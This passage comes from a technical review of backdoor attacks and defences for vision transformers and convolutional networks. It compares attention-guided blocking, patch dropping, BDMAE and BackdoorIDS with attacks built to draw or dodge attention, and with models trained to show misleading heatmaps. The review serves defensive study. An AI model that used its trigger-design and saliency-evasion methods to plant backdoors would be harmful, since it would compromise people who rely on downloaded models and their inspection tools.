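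For CaiT, even the overall drop in clean accuracy is uncertain. Before blocking, the preprint reports 85.3% clean accuracy and 83.9% attack success, while the later paper reports 81.7% and 81.6%. Both versions report the same figures after blocking, so blocking lowered CaiT's clean accuracy by either 11.1 or 7.5 points, depending on which baseline is right.

The overlap figures look low for a defence that works this well. Two squares of equal size with an intersection over union of 0.47 share about 64% of their area, so a typical square on ViT-Base would leave about a third of the trigger exposed. This may be partly because the average includes images on which the attack failed. The map is always computed for the predicted class, so when the network predicts the true class, the map should peak on the object. Consistent with this, the overlap is highest for CaiT, where the attack succeeded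 most often, and lowest among the three attention networks for PatchConv, where it succeeded least. The maps may therefore locate the trigger considerably better on the images the network misclassified.

### Why the convolutional networks gained nothing

On ResNet-50, the black square rarely covered the trigger. It covered part of the object instead, which can help the attacker by leaving less evidence for the correct class. When Subramanya and colleagues applied the square to the mountain bike images, attack success on ResNet-50 rose from 42% to 62%, and the share of clean mountain bikes it recognised fell from 74% to 38%.

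To test whether Grad-CAM caused the failure, they tried two other saliency methods, Score-CAM and FullGrad, on ResNet-18. Attack success after blocking was 42.2% with Score-CAM and 43.2% with FullGrad, compared with 41.8% without a defence. They concluded that the architecture caused the failure, not the saliency method.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Testing three methods on one network does not rule out others, and the test omitted LIME, which had the highest recovery rates in Lin and colleagues' comparison. Blocking also worked about as well on PatchConv as on the transformers, even though PatchConv computes its features with convolutions and uses attention only in the final block that pools them. Self-attention throughout the network therefore does not seem necessary for the trigger to be easy to find. An attention layer at the end, through which all the evidence for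 a class has to pass, may be enough.

The failure on convolutional networks also seems to conflict with Februus, which brought attack success close to zero on four of them, but the attacks were different. Doan and colleagues used visible triggers that the networks had seen many times in training, and a network can develop strong, specific features for such a pattern. In the hidden-trigger attack, the network never sees the trigger during training, so the backbone cannot adapt to it. Subramanya and colleagues give blocking results only for the hidden trigger, WaNet and a blended overlay. They did not test blocking against BadNets patches on any network, so their study does not show how much of the contrast between transformers and convolutional networks is specific to hidden triggers.

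### Squares of the wrong size, and triggers without a location

To test what happens when the defender misjudges the trigger's size, Subramanya and colleagues varied the side of the blocked square from 10 to 70 pixels (0.2% to 9.8% of the image) and kept the trigger at 30×30. Attack success was lowest when the two sizes matched, and it was below the undefended rate at every size (almost every size, according to the preprint). Accuracy on clean images of the source classes changed little.

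A small square would be expected to help less, since a 10×10 square can hide at most a ninth of the trigger. It still helps somewhat, which means the backdoor sometimes fails unless nearly the whole pattern is visible. The weaker result for large squares is harder to explain, because a 70×70 square in the right place would cover the whole trigger. A larger window may be more likely to land on the object instead. Attention on the object is spread over a wide area, so its total keeps growing with the window, whereas the trigger's total stops growing once the window contains all of it. A large square that misses the trigger also hides more of the object.

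The sweep is reassuring for defenders who misjudge the size of a 30×30 trigger, but it doesn't cover attackers who use a larger one. A 30×30 square hides at most a quarter of a 60×60 trigger. Attackers have a reason to use the larger size, because in Saha and colleagues' two-class experiment it reduced accuracy on triggered source images to 11.8%, compared with 43.7% for the 30×30 trigger.

Subramanya and colleagues found that blocking the most attended region of WaNet's warped images reduced attack success on ViT-Base from 41.8% to 36.0%, even though no square can cover the whole warp. Blocking a random region reduced it to 39.6%. If all ten pairs went into these averages, the difference between the two methods is 18 images out of 500. Their explanation is that the attention map highlights the part of the image that does most to push it towards the target class, so covering that part weakens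 the attack even if the rest of the warp remains.

Blocking had a larger effect on a blended Hello Kitty overlay, lowering attack success on ViT-Base from 86% to 65.2% over five pairs of classes, but it did not stop the attack. A 30×30 square covers less than 2% of such an overlay, so perhaps the network relied mainly on one distinctive part of the cartoon. Subramanya and colleagues don't report results for a randomly placed square here, so it's unclear how much of the drop is due to attention.

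### Covering the region during training

The obvious way to recover the lost clean accuracy is to train the network on images with part of the object covered. Subramanya and colleagues call the first of their two training methods attention blocking. The defender computes the attention map for each training image, paints a black 30×30 square over the peak and trains on the altered image without changing its label.

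They also expected this to weaken the backdoor. For example, a network might recognise unicycles by the hub of the wheel. If the hub is always covered, the network has to use the frame, the saddle and the rider to get the label right. A small trigger at test time then has to outweigh evidence from many parts of the image.

The square should also help more directly against visible triggers. The map of a poisoned training image ought to peak on the trigger, so the square would hide the pattern the attacker wants the network to learn. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes a more aggressive method, which uses Grad-CAM to find triggers in unlabelled training images and then discards those images. Neither approach can remove a hidden trigger, because it never appears in the training set. The poisoned images carry faint noise over their whole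 area, and a square that hides 1.8% of them leaves nearly all of the noise in place. Any benefit against the hidden-trigger attack must come from the general effect of spreading the evidence.

The second method, token dropping, deletes the tokens of the most attended region. This works because a transformer can process any number of tokens, and each token already carries its position, so the remaining ones keep their places. The network then receives part of a real image, whereas attention blocking gives it an unnatural image with a black square in it. Token dropping also leaves fewer tokens to process, so training takes less compute.

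Subramanya and colleagues report results for ViT-Base with the hidden-trigger attack, before and after the usual test-time blocking. Source accuracy is accuracy on clean images of the source classes.

| Training | Source accuracy, no blocking | Attack success, no blocking | Source accuracy, with blocking | Attack success, with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.4% | 61.4% | 73.2% | 16.4% |
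| Attention blocking | 79.8% | 59.0% | 76.4% | 12.6% |
| Token dropping | 88.3% | 42.0% | 82.7% | 8.0% |

Attention blocking in training was meant to restore the source accuracy lost to the defence, and it recovers about three of the four points when blocking is also used at test time. It does little to weaken the backdoor itself. Without blocking at test time, attack success falls by only 2.4 points, or about 12 images in 500.

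Token dropping looks much better. It cut attack success by nearly 20 points before any blocking at test time, and adding that blocking left attack success at only 8.0%. But the exact source accuracies for token dropping, 88.33% and 82.67%, can't be averages over ten pairs of classes. With 50 images per pair, each pair's rate is a multiple of 2%, so an average over ten pairs must be a multiple of 0.2%. The two figures would fit an average over six pairs, or over three repetitions of all ten.

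If it was six pairs, the table's comparison is unfair, because the pairs differ so much. Source accuracy for the ordinary ViT-Base ranges from 42% for aeroplane wings to 92% for slot machines and unicycles, and its average over its six best pairs is also 88.33%. A different choice of pairs could therefore explain the whole apparent gain in accuracy and an unknown part of the change in attack success. A few other averages in the paper, such as 68.67% for BadNets on CaiT, do not fit ten pairs either. Listing the token-dropping results pair by pair, as the supplement does for test-time blocking, would resolve the question.

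It is also unclear whether the backbone stayed frozen when these two versions were trained, which changes what the results mean. The paper describes a single procedure, in which the backbone is frozen and only the final layer is trained. Neither the training methods section nor the supplement mentions an exception, but neither confirms that the backbone stayed frozen for these versions.

If the backbone was frozen, covering regions in training cannot have taught the network to distribute its attention differently, because no attention weight could change. The final layer could only learn to rely on other features that the backbone already supplied. That would fit the small effect of attention blocking but make the large effect of token dropping surprising.

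If instead the backbone was trained as well, the network could learn to draw on larger regions, as intended. However, the hidden-trigger attack depends on fixed features, so training the backbone also weakens it for a reason unrelated to attention. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) and the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) both describe the attack as effective only if the victim's pretrained model is fixed and known to the attacker. Retraining alone could therefore account for part of the fall from 61.4% to 42.0%. A control run with the same amount of training, but with either randomly chosen regions or no regions dropped, would settle this. Subramanya and colleagues report no such run.

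Later training methods have stopped BadNets patches more completely by other means. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a decoy branch to the network during training and reports attack success rates near or below 1% on three sizes of vision transformer.

### Attention and the architecture comparison

Attention makes the trigger easier to find, but Subramanya and colleagues argue that it also makes the attack easier. These are the attack success rates without any defence.

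| Network | BadNets | Hidden trigger | WaNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT | 68.7% | 81.6% | 29.3% | 59.9% |
| ViT-Base | 69.6% | 61.4% | 41.8% | 57.6% |
| VGG-16 | 63.0% | 55.0% | 12.8% | 43.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 56.2% | 41.8% | 26.0% | 41.3% |
| PatchConv | 46.2% | 38.4% | 35.4% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 52.4% | 34.8% | 32.2% | 39.8% |
| ResMLP | 27.0% | 23.2% | 27.8% | 26.0% |

The two transformers are at the top and ResMLP, which has no attention, is at the bottom. PatchConv fits the argument less well, since it has an attention block but is about as robust as the ResNets. The order also depends on the attack. VGG-16 is among the most vulnerable networks to patches but by far the least vulnerable to WaNet. The networks also differ in much more than attention, including how they were trained.

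To isolate the cause, Subramanya and colleagues replaced the self-attention in a small vision transformer with the mixing layer of ResMLP. They kept everything else, including the CLS token and the position vectors, neither of which ResMLP has. In self-attention, the weights used to combine patches depend on the patches' content, so a trigger whose key matches the right queries can receive a large share of the weight. ResMLP's layer combines patches using a table of learned weights that is fixed after training, so a patch in a given position always gets the same share, whatever it contains.

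The average success rate of the three attacks fell from 50.9% to 37.4%. This is better evidence than the comparison between finished networks, because only one component changed. But the change also weakened WaNet, so the modified network may be worse at preserving fine detail of any kind, which would explain its lower clean accuracy.

Subramanya and colleagues also pasted triggers onto half of ImageNet and trained a linear classifier to tell from a network's features whether an image had one. The classifier did best on ViT's features. When the backbone is frozen, the final layer can respond to a trigger only if the features retain some trace of it. But the classifier's accuracy was not consistently related to attack success across networks, and the researchers do not consider the experiment conclusive. In their supplement, the text and the figure caption also contradict each other on whether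 VGG-16 scored high or low.

Most of ResMLP's advantage disappears when the whole network is trained on poisoned data. Subramanya and colleagues trained a small vision transformer and ResMLP from scratch on data containing BadNets images, using five pairs of classes and 50 epochs. The attack succeeded on 98.4% of triggered images with the transformer and 89.2% with ResMLP, compared with 69.0% and 27.0% when the backbones were frozen. The large gap with frozen backbones therefore seems to reflect mainly how well each network's existing features happen to detect a coloured square. A network without attention is still vulnerable if it can learn a feature for the trigger.

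### What a frozen backbone leaves untested

Freezing the backbone also affects what the blocking results mean, because the attention matrices are computed entirely within the backbone and poisoning can't change them. A triggered photograph therefore gets the same attention weights from the backdoored network as from the clean one. Gradient rollout differs between the two networks only because it also uses the gradient of the class score, which passes through the poisoned final layer.

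The experiment shows that gradient rollout can trace how a normally trained vision transformer passes information about a conspicuous coloured square to the CLS token, but not that it can still do so when the attacker has some influence over the route. The paper's threat model includes attackers who train the whole network, but none of the blocking tests cover them.

Poisoned data alone can also change attention if the victim trains the backbone, but it isn't obvious whether this helps the attacker or the defender. A network trained on many poisoned images with the same visible patch might learn to attend to it strongly, which would make blocking more effective. It might also learn to pass the signal to other patches in an early layer. The transformer with 98.4% attack success would have been a good test, but Subramanya and colleagues report no blocking result for it.

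For hidden triggers, such a test would need a different attack. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found the original attack fragile even when only the last layer was retrained. It succeeded 69% of the time on a variant of AlexNet, the older convolutional network for which Saha and colleagues had designed it, but as little as 18% on ResNet-18. Souri and colleagues later developed a hidden-trigger attack that works on networks trained from scratch. They alter the poisoned images so that training on them moves the network's weights toward misclassifying triggered images, whereas the original attack relied on matching features. They retrain their own copy of the network several times while altering the images, so that the poison stays effective as the weights change. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, the attack succeeded on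 85.3% of triggered images with ResNet-18. The 2024 paper appeared well after this attack but does not include it.

*Using Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning to Keep Backdoors at Bay* (Li, 2024) tests blocking as a baseline for another defence, on a small vision transformer fine-tuned on poisoned data. Blocking covered a 30×30 square around the highest point of the gradient rollout map. With one kind of BadNets patch, attack success after blocking was 12.6% on CIFAR-10 and 7.6% on a reduced version of ImageNet. With a white patch, it was 34.7% and 54.4%. Blocking can therefore still find a trigger after the backbone has learned from poisoned images, but how often it does depends heavily on what the trigger looks like. Against nine other attacks, most of which do not use a patch, attack success stayed close to 100% in almost every case.

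None of the attackers in these experiments took the defence into account. An attacker who can only add poisoned images still chooses the trigger. They could make it larger than the blocked square, paste it in two places, or test many patterns on a public backbone and keep one that draws little attention. Attackers have since begun to design triggers with the attention map in mind, as in *PASTA* (2026), an attack on vision transformers whose trigger causes no noticeable shift in attention.

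## Dropping, shuffling and restoring patches without an attention map (2022–2026)

Attention-guided blocking uses the attention map to choose one part of the image to cover. A defender can instead cover many parts in turn and check how the model's output changes. This takes more computation but needs no attention weights, so it also works on convolutional networks and on models that the defender can query but not inspect.

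### Counting label changes

*Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2022) uses two random operations on image patches. (Khoa Doan, the first author, is not the Doan who designed Februus.) PatchDrop removes some of the patches, while PatchShuffle keeps them all but rearranges them. The defender divides the image into patches using a grid that need not match the model's own.

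They fine-tuned two vision transformers and three convolutional networks on data in which fewer than 10% of the images carried a trigger. With the standard vision transformer, the BadNets attack succeeded on 96.5% to 98.5% of triggered images, depending on the dataset. Dropping even a few patches lowered that rate sharply, because the whole trigger sits in one small area. Accuracy on clean images fell much less, and on small photographs and traffic signs the transformer lost only a little accuracy when nearly half of the image was missing.

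Triggers that cover the whole image, such as the faint reflection that ReFool adds, behave differently. Dropping patches leaves much of the reflection in place, so it doesn't separate triggered images from clean ones. Shuffling patches does separate them, because it breaks up the object and the model stops recognising clean images, while the attack success rate barely falls. Khoa Doan and colleagues suggest that the transformer learns to respond to the trigger wherever its pieces end up.

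A patch trigger therefore makes the label change unusually often under dropping, and a whole-image trigger makes it change unusually rarely under shuffling. The defence counts both:

1. Apply each operation T times to every image in a small clean set (fewer than 1,000 images) and count how often the predicted label changes.
2. Set one threshold at the 90th percentile of the counts for dropping and another at the 10th percentile of the counts for shuffling.
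3. Compute both counts for each incoming image. Flag it if the first is above its threshold or the second is below.

The best setting for dropping was about 10% of an 8×8 grid, or six cells. If a trigger fits inside one cell, a single trial has a 9% chance (6/64) of removing it. Over 20 trials, the chance of removing it at least once is 86%. This is enough to flag an image if clean images almost never change label, but not to repair it. The trigger survives most trials, so a majority vote would return the attacker's class.

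These are the results for the standard vision transformer:

| Dataset | BadNets images flagged | Clean images flagged (BadNets model) | ReFool images flagged | Clean images flagged (ReFool model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 0.5% | 90.0% | 16.8% |
| German traffic signs | 94.9% | 1.2% | 84.1% | 4.4% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 95.8% | 35.3% | 90.9% | 12.3% |

The paper's text reports a false-alarm rate below 3% for BadNets on transformers, but the TinyImageNet figure contradicts this. That figure is also too high for the stated thresholds. At most 10% of clean images can lie above a 90th percentile and at most 10% below a 10th percentile, so the two tests together should flag at most about 20% of clean images if the calibration images are typical. Either the calibration images were not typical or this row comes from other thresholds. The method looks good on small, easy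 images, but its false-alarm rate on harder photographs is uncertain.

Dropping patches also detected BadNets triggers in convolutional networks. With ResNet-18, it flagged between 88.8% and 99.0% of triggered images, but also at least 10% of clean ones. Blocking had failed on this network, where the blocking square seldom landed on the hidden trigger. Random dropping doesn't need an attention map to choose which patches to remove.

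A victim who trains the model can use the same counts to clean the training data. Khoa Doan and colleagues trained for 50 epochs on the poisoned set, flagged every image whose label changed in any dropping trial or stayed the same in any shuffling trial, and retrained on the rest. The attack success rate of BadNets on the standard transformer fell to 10.0% on CIFAR-10, 0.5% on traffic signs and 0.5% on TinyImageNet. The 10% probably means the backdoor was gone, because a tenth of CIFAR-10 images belong to the target class and a healthy model assigns them to it. Clean accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point.

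An attacker can build redundancy into the trigger. The backdoor in *DF-LoGiT* (2026) needs only two of its three trigger patches, so it often still works when patches are dropped at random.

### Redrawing the hidden patches

To repair an image rather than flag it, a defender has to remove the trigger in most trials, which means hiding most of the picture. *Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023) made this possible with a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing parts of photographs, which can redraw a recognisable picture from a quarter of the patches. A trigger is unrelated to the rest of the scene, so the autoencoder is unlikely to redraw it once it is hidden.

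Their method, BDMAE, sees only the label that the suspect model returns. It works on a 14×14 grid:

1. Classify the image and note the label.
2. Hide a random 75% of the patches, let the autoencoder redraw them, and classify the result. Do this 25 times, in five rounds of five.
3. Give each patch an image score. Within each round, merge the redrawn patches into one complete picture and compare it with the original using structural similarity, an index that equals 1 for identical images. Patches that look very different after redrawing score high.
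4. Give each patch a label score, the share of the 25 trials in which the patch was hidden and the label changed.
5. Refine each score ten times. Hide half of the most suspicious patches, preferring neighbours, then redraw and classify. If the label changes, raise the scores of the hidden patches by 0.05 and lower those of the other suspects by the same amount. If it doesn't, do the reverse.
6. Average the two scores, redraw the patches above each of five thresholds, merge the five versions and classify the merged image.

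The refinement matters because the initial label scores only weakly distinguish trigger patches from the others. Suppose the trigger lies inside one patch and the label changes exactly when a mask hides that patch. The trigger patch then scores about 0.75. Every other patch scores about 0.56, because a mask hides both it and the trigger in about 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of trials. With only 25 trials, chance can easily hide that difference. Larger triggers are even harder to find. If a trigger spans nine patches and the label changes only when all nine are hidden, a random mask changes it with a probability of 0.75⁹, or 7.5%, which is about two trials in 25. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues found that the label score suits small triggers and the image score suits large ones.

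They tested small coloured squares and, on the larger images, also 15×15-pixel icons. These are averages over triggers with the larger of two autoencoders:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Accuracy on triggered images before | Accuracy on triggered images after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 0.9% | 91.1% |
| German traffic signs | 98.5% | 98.4% | 1.4% | 96.0% |
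| ImageNet, 10 classes | 89.5% | 83.9% | 9.7% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 84.0% | 72.6% | 0.5% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 82.3% | 69.5% | 0.2% | 73.9% |

On small images the repair barely lowers clean accuracy. On ImageNet it lowers it by up to 13 percentage points, compared with two points for blocking on ViT-Base, and the loss is about the same for a model with no backdoor. Part of the loss comes from the image score. On large photographs the autoencoder gets background and fine detail wrong, so harmless patches look suspicious and the method redraws them. With the label score alone, clean accuracy on 100 classes was about 73%.

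BDMAE can handle triggers that no single square would cover. One attack used a different scatter of coloured curves for each image, and BDMAE lowered its success rate from 98.4% to 13.0% on CIFAR-10, though the rate was still 27.4% on traffic signs. But the trigger has to be local. The "blended" attack in these experiments was a faint 15×15 patch of noise in one corner, and Sun and colleagues say a trigger over the whole image would need an extra transformation first. All the classifiers they attacked were convolutional, so the evidence for vision transformers is indirect.

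The procedure calls the classifier 47 times per image: once at the start, 25 times for the random masks, 20 times for the refinement and once at the end. The autoencoder runs 50 times. In *BDFirewall*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object to making so many queries and train a separate network to spot patches that look out of place without querying the classifier.

Some repair methods alter the whole image instead of searching for the trigger. In *Lite-BD*, Miah and Bi (2026) compared two that disturb the image and then restore it with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. On CIFAR-10 these took an average of 1.7 and 6.2 seconds per image, and a 6×6 BadNets patch still succeeded at least 98.8% of the time, possibly because the diffusion model redrew the patch. Their own method shrinks the image and enlarges it with a network that adds detail, which takes about 0.05 seconds.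 It lowered the success rate of BadNets to 2.4% on CIFAR-10 but only to around 50% on traffic signs. Locating a solid patch and removing it completely can therefore be worthwhile, since the patch can survive treatment that destroys fainter triggers.

### Watching for a jump

The remaining method, *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), doesn't require the trigger's location. It masks more and more of an image and looks for the point where the trigger stops working. It is designed for pretrained vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers (an embedding) for other systems to use. Users of such an encoder may have no class labels to count.

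The idea relies on attention hijacking, in which an active trigger draws most of the encoder's attention away from the rest of the image. Hiding other patches therefore barely changes the embedding. Once enough of the trigger is hidden, attention returns to the ordinary content and the embedding changes abruptly. A clean image's embedding changes gradually as patches are hidden.

BackdoorIDS divides the image into a 16×16 grid of patches and hides them one after another in random order. It encodes only the first three quarters of the resulting sequence, about 192 images, because embeddings of clean images also shift abruptly when almost nothing is left. It then multiplies the average distance between the first five embeddings by a factor s to get a radius. DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, groups embeddings that are linked by chains of neighbours within this radius. If the sequence forms more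 than one group, the method flags the image.

The radius adapts to each image. With an active trigger, the first five embeddings are almost identical, so the radius is tiny and the later jump splits the sequence. In a clean image, the early steps are about as large as the later ones, so the sequence is not split.

Huang and colleagues tested five backdoored encoders, counting every flagged image as a classification error:

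| Attack and encoder | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 95.8% | 17.4% | 4.5% | 79.1% | 65.7% |
| Drupe, ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 75.0% | 56.0% |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% | 6.9% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| BadCLIP, vision transformer | 95.8% | 25.8% | 4.1% | 61.4% | 46.9% |
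| BadVision, vision transformer | 97.0% | 23.8% | 3.0% | – | – |

BadVision attacks the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5, a language model that can describe pictures, so it has no classification accuracy. Its trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, which neither BDMAE nor a single black square could remove. The 97% is based on only 100 triggered images. The weaker result for Drupe is less serious than it looks, because about half of the images BackdoorIDS missed didn't activate the backdoor.

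The false alarms are a bigger problem. Only 5% of the test images had a trigger, so for BadCLIP on the vision transformer there were about 2,400 correct alarms and 12,200 false ones, meaning about five in six alarms were wrong. Triggers would presumably be much rarer in real use. An 8×8 grid reduced the false alarm rate on this model to 6.7% and the detection rate to 86.4%. It also needs only a quarter as many passes, so it seems the better default. The defender must also choose s without having seen an attack. The experiments used 5 for the two smaller encoders and 50 for those with large-scale pretraining.

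In the same experiments, patch dropping and shuffling flagged 83.0% of BadCLIP images on the vision transformer, 63.1% on ResNet-50 and 41.0% of BadVision images, with false-alarm rates between 26% and 32%. These detection rates are well below those Khoa Doan and colleagues reported. The BadCLIP and BadVision triggers were produced by optimisation, so they may be more robust to missing patches than a plain square. BackdoorIDS can also miss backdoors in the final classification layer, because they leave the embedding unchanged. The same team later measured a detection rate of 5% against one such attack in *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

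### What the attention map saves

| Method | Access to the model | Clean images needed | Passes per image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-guided blocking | Attention weights and gradients | None | 2 forward, 1 backward | Repaired image |
| Dropping and shuffling | Predicted labels | Up to 1,000, for thresholds | 2T + 1 (41 if T = 20) | Flag |
| BDMAE | Predicted labels | None, but a pretrained autoencoder | 47, plus 50 restorations | Repaired image |
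| BackdoorIDS | Embeddings | None | About 192 | Flag |

An attention map's clearest advantage is speed, since the other methods need dozens of trials or more. But the defender needs full access to the model and has no check on whether the map has located the trigger correctly. After blocking that location, the defender accepts the model's second prediction, whatever it is. BDMAE, by contrast, raises a patch's score during refinement only if hiding that patch has changed the label.

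Sun and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison by running Februus on the same networks as BDMAE. They used two newer variants of Grad-CAM and chose the best threshold for each attack in hindsight. On the small convolutional network from the original Februus paper, Februus did as well as BDMAE, with 90% to 91% accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 images. On VGG-16, its accuracy was 45.7% with one variant and 77.5% with the other. So the near-zero attack success rates originally reported for Februus depended partly on the network, and a search by trial depends less on the architecture than a saliency map does. This comparison is weak evidence about vision transformers, whose maps locate triggers better.

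An attacker can defeat blocking by keeping the peak of the attention map away from the trigger. Random masks ignore attention, so defeating them takes a trigger that still works when parts of it are missing, or one whose removal changes the output too gradually to notice.

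## Triggers that draw attention and triggers that leave it unchanged (2021–2025)

The first attackers to design backdoors specifically for vision transformers tried to make the trigger attract as much attention as possible, because they expected a trigger that dominates the attention to be easy to connect to the target class. Later attackers designed triggers that barely change where the model attends.

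### Triggers that attract attention

In *DBIA*, Lv, Ma and colleagues (2021) considered an attacker who works at a site that distributes trained models. The attacker can alter a model but has only unrelated images, not its training data. The attacker computes a 48×48 square that draws the model's attention away from the rest of the image, then adjusts a small share of the model's weights so that the square produces the target class. Because the model attends mainly to the square, the unrelated images behind it interfere less with what the model has already learned.

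On ImageNet, DBIA succeeded on 79.3% of triggered images with the standard vision transformer, 97.4% with DeiT (a version that needs less training data) and 98.2% with Swin (which computes attention within small windows). Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. The ratio of attention on the trigger to attention on the background was 7.2 for the standard transformer, 15.2 for DeiT and 1.4 for Swin. The trigger is a square covering 4.6% of the image. If the ratio compares average attention per patch, the trigger received about 26% of all attention in the standard transformer and 42% in DeiT. If it compares totals, the shares were 88% and 94%. Swin had the lowest ratio and the highest success rate, so a backdoor can work without drawing much more attention to the trigger than to the background.

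*You Are Catching My Attention* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) examined how a trigger's position on the patch grid affects the attack. With the smallest DeiT, a white 16×16 square that exactly filled one patch succeeded on 96.3% of images. Moving the square eight pixels horizontally and vertically, so that it straddled four patches, lowered the rate to 91.1%. ResNet-18 showed no such drop. DeiT's attention rose clearly at the square when it filled one patch, but not when it straddled several.

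The BadViT attack uses a trigger that fits inside one patch and attracts attention in every layer. The trigger sits in the top left corner, where ordinary photographs rarely attract much attention. The attacker knows the model's weights but can only add mislabelled images to the training data. On six transformers, BadViT succeeded on 100% of triggered images and lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.5 points. When 0.2% of the training images carried the trigger, it succeeded 95.3% of the time, whereas a plain white square failed even at 1%.

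*TrojViT* (Zheng, Lou and Jiang, 2022) splits the trigger into patch-sized pieces and puts them over the patches that most influence the target class. The attacker can use RowHammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells, to change a model that is already running. On the small DeiT, with a nine-patch trigger and 880 flipped bits, the attack succeeded on 99.96% of images and clean accuracy fell by 0.3 points. Designing the trigger to attract attention as well added little to the success rate, which was already 96.8% when the trigger was designed only to produce the target class.

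### How the attention map exposes them

Any attention the trigger gains comes from the rest of the image. With the standard transformer and DeiT, DBIA's attacker maximises attention rollout, a map that a defender might also compute. A successful trigger of this kind should produce a bright spot where it sits. BadViT's trigger is also easy to block because it sits in a corner, where a black square is unlikely to hide the object. *PASTA* notes that these attacks have another weakness, since they rely on the trigger appearing in the same position as during training.

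Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Backdoor Attack Against Vision Transformers via Attention Gradient-Based Image Erosion* that a defender could defeat such triggers just by discarding the most attended patches. The papers that introduced DBIA, BadViT and TrojViT don't report attack success rates after blocking, which researchers measured only later. Zheng and colleagues do argue that covering the most attended patch cannot stop a trigger made of several pieces, and they report that blocking lowers clean accuracy by more than 5%. They also consider TrojViT immune to patch dropping and shuffling because it changes the model after training. Cleaning the training data would not stop such an attack, but a defender could still drop or shuffle patches in incoming images and count how often the label changes.

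Yuan and colleagues tested patch dropping against BadViT on 500 triggered and 500 clean images, with 100 trials per image and a drop rate of 1%. They report true positive and true negative rates of 99.6% each. They call the result a failure and interpret the true negative rate as the share of clean images flagged by mistake, although these rates would normally mean almost perfect detection.

The arithmetic suggests that their interpretation is right and the label is wrong. A drop rate of 1% removes about two of the 196 patches, so ten trials have only about a 10% chance of removing a one-patch trigger. Yet after ten trials the method flagged 70.9% of triggered images and 70.7% of clean ones, so it was probably flagging most images whether or not they had a trigger. No setting separated triggered images from clean ones. At a drop rate of 10%, with 100 trials, the method flagged 15.0% of triggered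 images and 17.4% of clean ones.

### Training a model to produce a misleading heatmap

Other attackers had already targeted saliency maps directly. *HaS-Nets* (2020) describes an attack variant that evaded Februus on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

*Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) trained models to change their explanations when a trigger appears. In the simplest version, the prediction stays the same and the heatmap shows a pattern the attacker chose. In a "red-herring" attack, the prediction also changes, and the heatmap can highlight a harmless part of the image. In a "full disguise" attack, the prediction changes but the heatmap stays as it was in the original model, so it reveals neither the trigger nor the new prediction.

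These attacks worked against saliency methods based on gradients, on class activation maps (the family that includes Grad-CAM) and on passing relevance scores back through the layers. Noppel and colleagues also used full disguise to get past backdoor detectors that rely on saliency maps. Doan and colleagues had found that forcing a heatmap to stay blank damaged the network and lowered its confidence. Full disguise instead aims for a heatmap that looks ordinary to the defender.

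The attacker must control the training, so this is a risk mainly for people who download models. Lv and colleagues suggest combining DBIA with a similar penalty that steers Grad-CAM away from the trigger, but they did not test it. Noppel and colleagues did not include attention rollout in the three families of methods they attacked, but a malicious trainer could probably target it the same way, since gradients can pass through the attention matrices too. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) proposes a defence against explanation-aware backdoors.

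### Faint and spread-out changes

Guo and colleagues designed their attack, AGEB, to have no localised trigger. It selects the roughly 40% of an image's pixels with the highest attention gradients in a pretrained transformer and darkens them slightly by mixing in the darkest values nearby. It also adds a faint constant signal. The attacker publishes the altered images with false labels, without knowing which model the victim will train. Across three transformers and three datasets, the attack succeeded on 95.1% to 99.9% of triggered images, and clean accuracy fell by at most 2.6 points.

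Although this attack is named for its use of attention, choosing pixels by attention raised its success rate in only one of three versions. Guo and colleagues compared the attention-guided choice with a random one, using the small DeiT on ten ImageNet classes. Darkening alone succeeded on 70.3% of images with the attention-guided choice and 78.0% with the random one. With the constant signal added, the rates were 89.3% and 91.6%. When they also mixed the darkened image with the original, the attention-guided choice did better, at 94.8% compared with 90.5%.

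Guo and colleagues did not test AGEB against any defences. It should resist blocking for the same reason as WaNet, since a single black square cannot cover 40% of an image. But blocking partly weakened Subramanya and colleagues' blended overlay, so it might weaken AGEB too.

The attacker in *MEGATRON* (Gong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) has even less control, supplying correctly labelled images without knowing the victim's model or its training method. The poisoned images work like those in the hidden-trigger attack, but the attacker first optimises the trigger on a separate transformer. This raises attention across an area that can be larger than the trigger, so the brightest point on the attention map may lie beside the trigger. The attacker also divides the trigger into eight parts. Each triggered image shows one part faintly and the other seven even more faintly, and the backdoor can be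 activated whichever part is most visible.

Megatron succeeded on about 96% of triggered images on each of four datasets, compared with 78% to 87% for the original hidden-trigger attack. The victim's transformer was a different model from the attacker's. Blocking helped only a little:

| Dataset | Attack success before blocking | Attack success after blocking |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 75.0% |
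| CIFAR-100 | 97.0% | 80.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 90.0% | 70.7% |

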